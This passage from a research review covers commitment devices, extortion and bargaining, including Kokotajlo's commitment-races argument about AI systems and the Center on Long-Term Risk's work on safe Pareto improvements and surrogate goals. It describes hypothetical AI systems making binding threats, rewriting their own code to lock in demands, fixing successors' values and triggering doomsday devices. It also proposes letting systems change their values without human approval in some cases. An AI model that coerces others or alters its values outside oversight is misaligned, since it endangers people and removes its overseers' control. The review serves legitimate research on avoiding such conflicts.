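The attack also requires the buyer to have a commitment device. The seller must send the item before the buyer decides whether to dispute it, so the seller can enforce its demand only if the buyer can bind itself in advance.

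A rival escrow contract resists these attacks whichever side commits first. It calls in an outside judge if the seller contests a dispute. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provoked a false dispute would risk losing its own money. Designers can therefore protect some contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient test for weaknesses in games where two players take turns and see each other's moves, but they prove that no efficient test is likely to exist for games in general.

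### Side payments that prevent cooperation

Commitment can also do damage when nobody threatens to destroy anything. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies players who can make binding offers to pay each other depending on what each does. Suppose two people each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

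A simple pair of offers seems to solve the problem. If each pays the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back. But if player 2 makes this offer, player 1 can do better with a different one. Player 1 offers to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. With a payment of 1.1, the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
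| Player 1 contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Player 1 does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Player 1 is now better off not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this, so it contributes and gets 0.1 rather than nothing. Player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while the players' combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. The offer both pays player 2 to contribute and makes contributing so expensive for player 1 that player 2 cannot count on it.

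Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if only that player could make offers. They prove that, in a two-player game, an outcome can be sustained only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. Here each player's solo payoff is 3, but the two can earn at most 4 together, so mutual contribution cannot be sustained. Side payments can even eliminate an efficient equilibrium that exists without them. In another of their examples, such an equilibrium gives each player 2, but each has a solo payoff of 3, so the equilibrium disappears once the players can make binding offers.

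The result depends on what the players may offer and how. In earlier theories where payments led to efficient contributions, people could pay only for each other's contributions, as in Andreoni and Varian's experiment. In *CoopEval*, a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. Jackson and Wilkie's players make their offers separately and at the same time. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns to make offers produces a certain type of efficient outcome more often than simultaneous offers do.

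### Why a little more credibility could do more damage

In the basic extortion case, a perfectly credible threat destroys nothing, because the target gives in. Clifton argues that making threats more credible could still increase the total damage from conflict until credibility becomes perfect. Clifton assumes that a party threatens only when it expects to gain. As commitments become more credible, more targets give in, so more parties find threats worthwhile. But while credibility is imperfect, some targets refuse, and a threatener that has bound itself must then carry out the threat. If the number of threats grows faster than the share of refusals shrinks, total losses rise.

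Only the last step is doubtful, because it depends on how quickly threats multiply. Clifton's essay does not give a model. A footnote cites some internal game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in support of the claim but does not state the assumptions.

It is easy to construct a case in which the argument holds. Return to the demand for 50, backed by the destruction of 60, but suppose that carrying out the threat costs some threateners nothing and others as much as 100, with every cost in between equally likely. All of them have devices that work, but only a share b of targets believe this and pay. The rest refuse. A threatener with cost k makes the threat if

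50b > k(1 − b).

| Targets who believe the threat | Threateners who make it | Threats they must carry out | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 80% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 33% | 60% | 15.3 |
| 60% | 75% | 40% | 29.3 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 22.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows what both sides lose when threats are carried out, averaged over all potential threateners, including those who make no threat. Raising belief from 20% to 60% more than quadruples the loss, but raising it further to 100% eliminates the loss.

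This example relies on targets wrongly doubting the threat. If every threatener has a working device, the sceptics should eventually learn to pay, so doubt can persist only if some threateners are bluffing. A target that cannot tell a real device from a fake one should pay only if at least five in six threats are real, because it gives up 50 to avoid losing 60.

The loss column also omits the payments, because they only transfer money between the parties. In the bottom row, where credibility is perfect, nothing is destroyed, but every target pays 50 and so is worse off than it would be without threats.

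Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that partial commitment power can be worse than none. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, but the first must publicly limit itself beforehand to one of two ranges of output. One range allows only low output. The other includes the amount the firm would choose if it could not commit, but also a very low amount that the rival might expect it to choose. Fearing this, the firm may pick the low-output range and earn about a third less than it would with no commitment power. It would avoid the loss if it could choose not to commit. The example does not involve threats, so it supports Clifton's argument only by analogy.

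### The case for credible deterrents

The counterargument is that weak threats also cause conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) counts the inability to make credible threats, along with the inability to make credible promises, among the main reasons cooperation fails.

Suppose an attacker can gain 30 by taking something that its victim values at 50. The victim could retaliate, which would cost the attacker 60 and the victim another 10, but it has no reason to do so once the attack is over. Without a commitment device, the attack goes ahead, for a net loss of 20. If a device makes retaliation automatic, an attacker who thinks it has more than a 50% chance of working will not attack.

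The device may still fail to deter, perhaps because the attacker does not believe in it. An attack followed by retaliation would waste 90, so the device reduces expected waste only if the chance of an attack once it is installed is below two ninths. But the victim loses 50 for certain without the device and 60 if deterrence fails, so it gains from installing the device as long as that chance is below five sixths. If the chance is between two ninths and five sixths, a purely defensive party would choose a device that increases expected waste.

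Nuclear deterrence relies on commitments of this kind. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Retaliation would then save nobody, but the possibility that a letter orders it may prevent the strike. Leskelä cites the Soviet control systems that could apparently launch a response based on sensor readings with very little human involvement. She notes that such simple triggers have nearly caused accidental launches, for example because of unusual weather. The Soviet Union also told outsiders little about its system, which limited its value as a deterrent.

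Landis and Schwartzbach use the letters to show how an enemy might defeat a deterrent by committing first. Suppose the enemy can read the prime minister's letter and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either trigger an attack by writing a deterrent letter or leave Britain unprotected by writing a peaceful one. If Britain had committed first, it could have used the same kind of order to make the enemy renounce retaliation. More credible commitments therefore help whichever side commits first, which may not be the defender.

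### Refusing to pay

A target can respond to extortion by binding itself never to pay. If the threatener can see this before it commits, it would gain nothing and lose 10 by making a threat, so it does not make one and the target keeps its 100.

The policy works less well when threateners cannot tell one target from another. If a share r of targets refuses, a threat is worth making as long as 50(1 − r) > 10r, or fewer than five in six targets refuse. Below that level, each target that refuses loses 10 more than it would by paying, and its refusal mainly helps the others by making threats a little less profitable. Every target would therefore like the rest to refuse while it remains free to pay. A public rule covering all targets, such as a government ban on its agencies paying ransoms, would avoid this problem if enforced.

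The order of commitments also matters to anyone trying to help a target. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with a bully, a victim and a third player whose final move makes the bully's threat harmful. If the third player commits first, it can bind itself to choose a milder outcome whenever the bully makes the threat. The victim then prefers to defy the bully, so the bully gives up the plan. If the third player commits last, it no longer has a reason to choose the milder outcome, and the threat succeeds.

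Leskelä suggests a simpler defence for AI systems. A complicated commitment may be credible only after its target has spent effort examining it. A party that expects a good deal will cooperate in the examination, but the target of a threat can refuse. The threatener may still bind itself, but that would be unwise if it knows that the target has not checked. This defence fails against a device so simple that the target understands it at a glance. Refusing can also hurt the target if the other party was trying to give a warning.

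A policy of never giving in has a similar drawback. A company that refuses to settle with anyone who mentions a lawsuit will go to court against plaintiffs who would have sued anyway. To avoid this, the company has to distinguish threats from warnings. That requires knowing what the other party would do without a commitment device, and a clever threatener will try to make its threat look like a warning.

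### Laws and filters

Courts already refuse to enforce some commitments. As Leskelä points out, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write a contract binding him to kill his hostages. This refusal makes threats harder to make binding than promises, at least for parties who need a court. It does nothing to prevent binding threats in disputes between governments, and little to prevent them in a smart contract that runs without anyone's permission.

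The parties may also be able to avoid a ban by wording their contracts differently. In the contribution game, player 1's offer includes a promise to pay player 2 if player 1 itself contributes. Jackson and Wilkie acknowledge that a court might not enforce this promise, because player 2 gives nothing in return. But they add that a player could get nearly the same effect by making the payment depend slightly on the other player's actions.

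The builders of a commitment system could restrict which commitments it accepts instead of relying on courts. Leskelä hopes that an arbitrator for AI systems could include minimal rules against aggression, which most users should want because extortion destroys value on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest offering only devices that lead to efficient outcomes, or only some of these, such as fair ones. Efficiency alone would not rule out the split of 4.2 to 1.2, because no other outcome is better for both players, so the builders would have to decide what is fair.

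One possible rule would reject any commitment to an action that hurts another party and that the device's owner would not otherwise take. This would block the extortion device but allow the fair contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player without a contract would defect anyway. It would also block automatic retaliation against an attacker. In the two-country example, it would rule out the plan that reduced the chance of war to one quarter, which country 1 accepts only under threat. But it could allow a settlement with conditional disclosure that gives country 1 an average of 0.55, because country 1 prefers this to the 0.5 it gets from its usual low offer.

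Applying the rule requires information about the device owner's payoffs, which are often private. A union that could afford a long strike and one that could not might submit identical commitments, but only the second would be making a threat. The wording doesn't identify threats either, because a promise to leave the target's property alone in return for 50 can describe the same arrangement as a threat to destroy it unless the target pays.

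No filter can catch every harmful contract written in code and also approve every harmless one. This follows from Rice's theorem, mentioned by Landis and Schwartzbach, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A threatener avoids this problem because its contract can require the victim to deploy one exact piece of code and punish anything else. A filter could likewise accept only contracts on an approved list, but it would then reject many harmless agreements that nobody had thought to include.

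Filters also cover only the systems they are built into. The target in the extortion case would willingly sign an approved contract to pay 50 if a device outside the system were set to destroy 60. Leskelä thinks that crude automatic mechanisms are well suited to destructive threats but may be unable to express complicated trade agreements. If so, a filter on the more sophisticated systems would not cover the most dangerous commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the possibility that AI-controlled weapons could also make threats conditional on complicated demands, which would remove one of the few practical limits on what a threatener can demand.

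## Incompatible commitments and the race to commit first

A binding threat succeeds when the target sees it in time to give way. If both parties bind themselves before either sees the other's commitment, neither can give way.

Suppose two parties, A and B, are dividing 100 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Each can bind itself to demand either 40 or 60. A demand for 40 always succeeds. A demand for 60 succeeds only if the other party demands 40, so it is the better choice whenever the other party is more than two-thirds likely to do that. If each party thinks the other is 70% likely to demand 40, both demand 60 and get nothing.

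In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems, each system can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but the other can verify this only after a delay. During that delay, both can lock in the demand, and together they would claim more than the whole resource. As in the two-country clash between limits of 0.75 and 0.85, greater credibility would not help, and perfect credibility rules out backing down afterwards.

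A could instead bind itself to demand 60 unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. But if B knows that A will withdraw in that case, B can bind itself to demand 95, and A will settle for 5. A may therefore prefer a demand it cannot withdraw, and B may prefer one for the same reason.

### How often commitments collide

The idea that simultaneous commitments can cause an impasse goes back to Schelling. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) points out that John Nash had used a similar game of simultaneous demands in 1953 to support the opposite view, that rational bargainers reach efficient agreements.

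Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's argument in 1982. In his model, a party can back down from its demand, but only that party knows how much it would lose by doing so. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement is possible, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when a large loss from backing down is unlikely. This is because a party that can probably back down without losing much risks little by attempting a commitment.

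Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, study attempts to commit that each have a small cost and succeed with a known probability q. If q is below 1, their model predicts a single outcome, in which conflict occurs with probability q².

A simple version with 100 units shows why. Suppose two uncommitted parties split the units evenly, and an uncommitted party accepts whatever a committed one leaves it. Two committed parties with incompatible demands get nothing. A party that tries to commit might as well demand everything or nearly everything. If q is 0.5 and the cost of an attempt is negligible, one party's average payoffs are as follows.

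| | Other party stays flexible | Other party tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 25 |
| Try to commit | 75 | 37.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both try to commit, and each averages 37.5 instead of 50. A quarter of the time, both attempts succeed and the parties fight. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, each party averages 50(1 − q²). When q is 0.1, they fight 1% of the time and average 49.5 each. When q is 0.9, they fight 81% of the time and average 9.5 each.

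In the extortion case, when everyone believed the threat, the target paid and nothing was destroyed. Here, more reliable commitments make conflict steadily more likely for any q below 1. If attempts never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. One party takes everything in two of them, and conflict is very likely in the third. With an attempt cost of 1 in the simple version, each party would try to commit 98% of the time, and they would fight 96% of the time.

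Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly rule out any choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, then analyze what remains, so they do not need to assume that the parties guess each other's plans correctly. An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concludes that, even though the parties can make side payments, the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has much more authority than the other.

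These results depend on how parties can escape their commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen note that if everyone knows exactly how much a party would lose by backing down, bargaining is efficient and commitments typically affect only who gets what. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, which leads to delay rather than permanent conflict. Negotiators begin with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse sooner. Dutta finds in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, even though they lose something by making concessions.

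### Imitating a stubborn bargainer

A party without a commitment device can gain some of the same advantage by pretending to be stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models negotiations in which some bargainers are obstinate and never change their demands. Ordinary bargainers have a reason to imitate them, because an opponent who believes it faces an obstinate bargainer will give in.

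Suppose A and B both demand 60 of the 100 units, and the value of a deal falls by 10% in each period of delay. A party that gives in gets 40. If it waits another period instead, it loses about 4 from the delay but gains 20 if the other party gives in. So waiting breaks even when the other party has roughly a one in five chance of giving in each period. In equilibrium, each ordinary party gives in at about that rate and averages only 40, which it could have had by giving in at the start. If one bargainer in ten is obstinate, only obstinate bargainers are still holding out after about eleven periods. In Abreu and Gul's full model, the delay disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate bargainer approaches zero.

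In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in laboratory experiments that included bargainers with obstinate demands. Subjects copied these demands, and the results broadly fitted the theory. The experiments also produced evidence of a complementary type, who accommodated obstinate bargainers from the start by opening with a compatible demand.

Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment gives more reason for optimism. In each pair, a proposer suggested how to divide 12 euros, in whole euros, and a responder accepted or rejected the division. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. In another, both could commit to a minimum at the same time.

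In theory, a selfish responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because she can always claim whatever the responder's commitment leaves. Her own commitment can only raise the risk of an impasse.

In fact, responders committed to about half of the money, or slightly more. When proposers could also commit, responders' demands were even closer to an equal split. Proposers also committed to an equal split, although the theory gave them no reason to. In the later rounds, players in both versions lost almost none of the available money, while those who played without commitments still lost a substantial amount. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results.

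The people in this experiment were dividing a small sum to which neither had a special claim, so half was an obvious compromise. An obvious compromise of this kind would not help two parties with different ideas about what is fair. People may also pay too little attention to the risk of making incompatible commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they would know the proposer's commitment first.

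### The race to commit first

A party that commits before its opponent can avoid a collision and get better terms. Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this advantage could lead highly capable AI systems to commit too early. His argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the target to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation.

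Kokotajlo's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows when it decides, not on clock time. If B learns of A's commitment before making its own, A has in effect moved first, even if B started thinking about the problem earlier. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before studying its opponents, since anything it learns about their commitments could influence its own choice.

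An agent also has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. More thought would lead to better commitments, but while it thinks, the agent loses the chance to influence others that are learning about it. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a shared pot grow or to end the game and take the larger part. Both benefit if the game continues, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

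Even a commitment meant to resist bullying can cause a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, and only later discover that they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

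Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50 units, because that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, two thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units, and they fight because each thinks the other is trying to force it to accept less than its fair share.

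### Objections to the race

Kokotajlo argues that even such intelligent agents might not foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to become wise about commitments. An agent could also be wiser than people in most respects and still make a mistake that nobody had anticipated.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself permanently by changing its own code, while few people could bind themselves permanently by force of will. Others might find its commitments easier to believe and its threats harder to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain it less, especially if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit a sign of weakness. He adds that people make brutal threats and fight costly wars where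 no authority can stop them.

An agent that rushes into commitments might also fall for other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not rely on it. He presents the whole argument tentatively, without a formal model to show how often races would occur.

The argument also assumes that agents give in to whoever commits first, but they could follow a different policy. Clifton mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for parties that disagree about fairness, in which a party sometimes accepts a demand it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other party to gain by making it. In the example above, B could accept A's demand for 67 units slightly less than three quarters of the time. A would then average just under 50 units, the share that B considers fair, though the parties would still fight about a quarter of the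 time. The policy works only if A learns of it before making a fixed demand.

### Choosing not to look

In this race, B's ability to see A's commitment makes B vulnerable to it. If B can verify that A has committed to demand 80, B's best response is to accept 20. If B has no way to learn of the commitment, it cannot influence B, so A has no reason to make it for that purpose.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a model in which agents can choose whether to learn about each other's commitments. The model has two phases, separated by the moment when both agents know which program the other has committed to use for bargaining. Before that moment, an agent can commit to limits on its program, open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Afterwards, the programs exchange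 demands. They either reach a compatible division or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their plans for that case.

A program could demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise refuse anything below 50% and fight if the two disagree. Agents can also commit partially, for example by leaving later decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles.

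DiGiovanni describes an agent, Alice, who wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. In the meantime, her opponent, Bob, might commit to a high demand, hoping that she will see it and give in. Alice can discourage him by blocking information about his commitments until she can make her own.

Suppose Alice will demand 50 of the 100 units unless she learns that Bob has locked in a higher demand. If she can receive that news, Bob can lock in a demand for 80 and get it. If she can't, demanding 80 gets him nothing, so he does better by demanding 50. But this deters Bob only if he knows that the news can't reach her, so Alice has to prove that she is not receiving information, which may be harder than proving a commitment.

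Bob might also close his channel. If each then commits to demanding 60, they will discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Alice also cannot make a commitment that depends on Bob's program while she cannot see it. A party that closes its channel to avoid threats therefore delays learning about offers it would like to accept.

A trusted server could remove the advantage of revealing a program first by revealing both programs at the same moment. The agents could still make incompatible demands, because each would have chosen its program without seeing the other's.

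DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It includes only two agents at a time, which leaves out reputation. DiGiovanni does not expect doubtful commitments or private information to change which remedies are most promising, but the model does not establish this. Because the model does not assume that the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, it can describe conflicts caused by wrong guesses, like the one between two parties that each demand 60.

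### Agreeing on a cheaper conflict

Parties that cannot always avoid incompatible commitments can try to make them less damaging. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments. If the parties' first commitments are incompatible, they bargain a second time, and then a third if the second fails. Their demands in later rounds could also be incompatible, so a hierarchy reduces the risk but does not remove it.

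The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more specific version called a renegotiation program. By default, it acts on the party's original demand. If the demands clash and both parties have renegotiation programs, each program proposes a less harmful outcome, and they carry it out if their proposals match.

In the Center's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands 50% and B demands 80%. If they fail to agree, both try to seize control, and B triggers a doomsday device. With their renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize control, but neither would use such a device. Suppose the original conflict is worth 0 to each and the milder conflict is worth 25. The programs change the outcome only when the demands are incompatible, as they are here, so each system gains 25.

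This arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off than under their original way of bargaining, however that would have ended. If p is the parties' original combination of strategies and f(p) is the changed version, the condition is

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p)

for every party i and every p that the change is meant to cover, where u_i is the party's payoff.

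Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In their model, each party has a delegate play a game for it, and the parties can change the game beforehand. Even if the parties have no idea how the delegates will play, under mild assumptions they can know that the change won't make either of them worse off. In a 2026 version by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the delegates play a "token game" whose result settles the real dispute.

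Safe Pareto improvements don't require the two parties to agree on what is fair, so they could help the two systems in Kokotajlo's example, which have different standards of fairness, as long as the systems had not already ruled them out. In the improvements the Center focuses on, each party also keeps its original demand, so neither has to give up bargaining power to take part.

### Why a party might refuse the safeguard

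Parties have less reason to avoid a conflict if it would be milder. In the successor example, suppose that A would always accept a demand from B for 50%. B is considering demanding 80%, which A might accept or might answer by insisting on 50%. The table shows how the fallback affects B's decision.

| What happens if the demands clash | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of A giving in that justifies B's demand for 80% |
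|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the doomsday device | 0 | 0 | More than 62.5% |
| Conflict without the device | 25 | 25 | More than about 45% |
| Each gets what it would have got by conceding | 20 | 50 | Any chance above zero |

If A always insists on 50% and the milder conflict leads B to raise its demand from 50% to 80%, A's payoff falls from 50 to 25. Making conflict milder would have helped A if the demands had stayed the same, but A has good reason to refuse if it expects the change to affect the demands.

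The Center is considering two conditions that could reassure A. Under participation independence, B makes the same demand whether or not A takes part in the arrangement. A can check this if it can read B's program and see what B would demand in each case. Under foreknowledge independence, which is stricter, B's demand does not depend on whether B expected A to take part. A may not be able to check this by reading the program, because B could have written a demand for 80% into it only because it expected a mild conflict. A would have to know how B chose the demand. The Center does not yet know which condition parties would require, and it calls its definitions provisional.

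The parties also have to choose the same safe Pareto improvement. Both might prefer many outcomes to a doomsday device, but one outcome may favour A and another B. If their proposals don't match, the original conflict goes ahead.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give conditions under which each party prefers to use the same improvement. Their method leaves neither party worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the example, A would get at least 20, because B demanded 80, and B would get at least 50, because A demanded 50. If A demands a and B demands b, these minimums are 100 − b for A and 100 − a for B. Whenever the demands add up to more than 100, the minimums add up to less than 100, so both can be met.

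The result depends partly on assumptions about the parties' beliefs and about whether each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. The Center wants to know whether the result holds under weaker assumptions, or when one party commits before the other. If committing second makes a party less willing to accept an improvement, waiting too long could be as harmful as committing too soon.

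Oesterheld has also pointed out that an improvement can be better for everyone than some default way of bargaining without being the best choice available. A party that can change its strategy might do better with one that is neither the default nor its improved version.

### Threats against something harmless

A surrogate goal makes threats less damaging by giving a party something harmless to care about. Clifton's example is an AI system that treats a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against what its owner values.

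In the extortion case, a threatener would spend 10 to destroy 60 of the target's 100 units if the target refused to pay 50. Suppose the target now responds to a threatened cloud simulation exactly as it would to the loss of 60, and that the threatener would spend 9 to run the simulation. The threatener prefers to threaten the simulation, because it is just as likely to be paid and loses 9 instead of 10 if the target refuses. If the target pays, the outcome is the same as before. If it refuses, it keeps all 100 units that its owner values, so the combined loss from a failed threat falls from 70 to 9.

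The target could bind itself to give in to the harmless threat just as often as it would have given in to the original one, without changing its values more broadly. The threatener would return to the original threat if the target gave in less often, and the target would concede more than it needed to if it gave in more often.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener can verify how the target will respond. A target that only pretended to care about clouds could refuse demands backed by threats involving them without losing anything, so a threatener with doubts would not switch from the original threat. The target might also refuse to adopt the goal, because people who could never have destroyed the 60 units might find it easy to simulate clouds. To avoid becoming vulnerable to them, the target would have to respond only to threateners who could have carried out the original threat.

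Timing matters more for surrogate goals than for renegotiation, which a party may be able to add to an existing demand. The Center thinks that a surrogate goal arguably works only if a party adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal will care about threats against it and has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. An agent that makes its demands first may choose them without regard to such threats, because it does not yet have anything to lose from them.

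### Planned tests of AI models

The Center thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that developers or early AI systems might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might prohibit an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult a human.

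The Center therefore plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements later. It also plans to test whether models fail to consider such improvements when they are relevant, or reason about them badly. The Center intends to focus on clear mistakes rather than on how cooperative a model is in general, because broader changes could have harmful side effects. For instance, a model trained to be cautious about commitments might delay one that would have made a conflict less damaging.

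If the tests find clear failures, the Center would share the data with safety teams at AI companies and work with them on remedies. It expects that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from the behaviour of current ones. If the results are uninformative, it plans to put more effort into theory and into preparing AI systems to help with the research.

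It is also developing a benchmark to find out which parts of that research AI systems can do reliably. In the Center's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. It plans to keep the benchmark internal for now, partly because training models on it could improve their general reasoning in ways that might also be dangerous.
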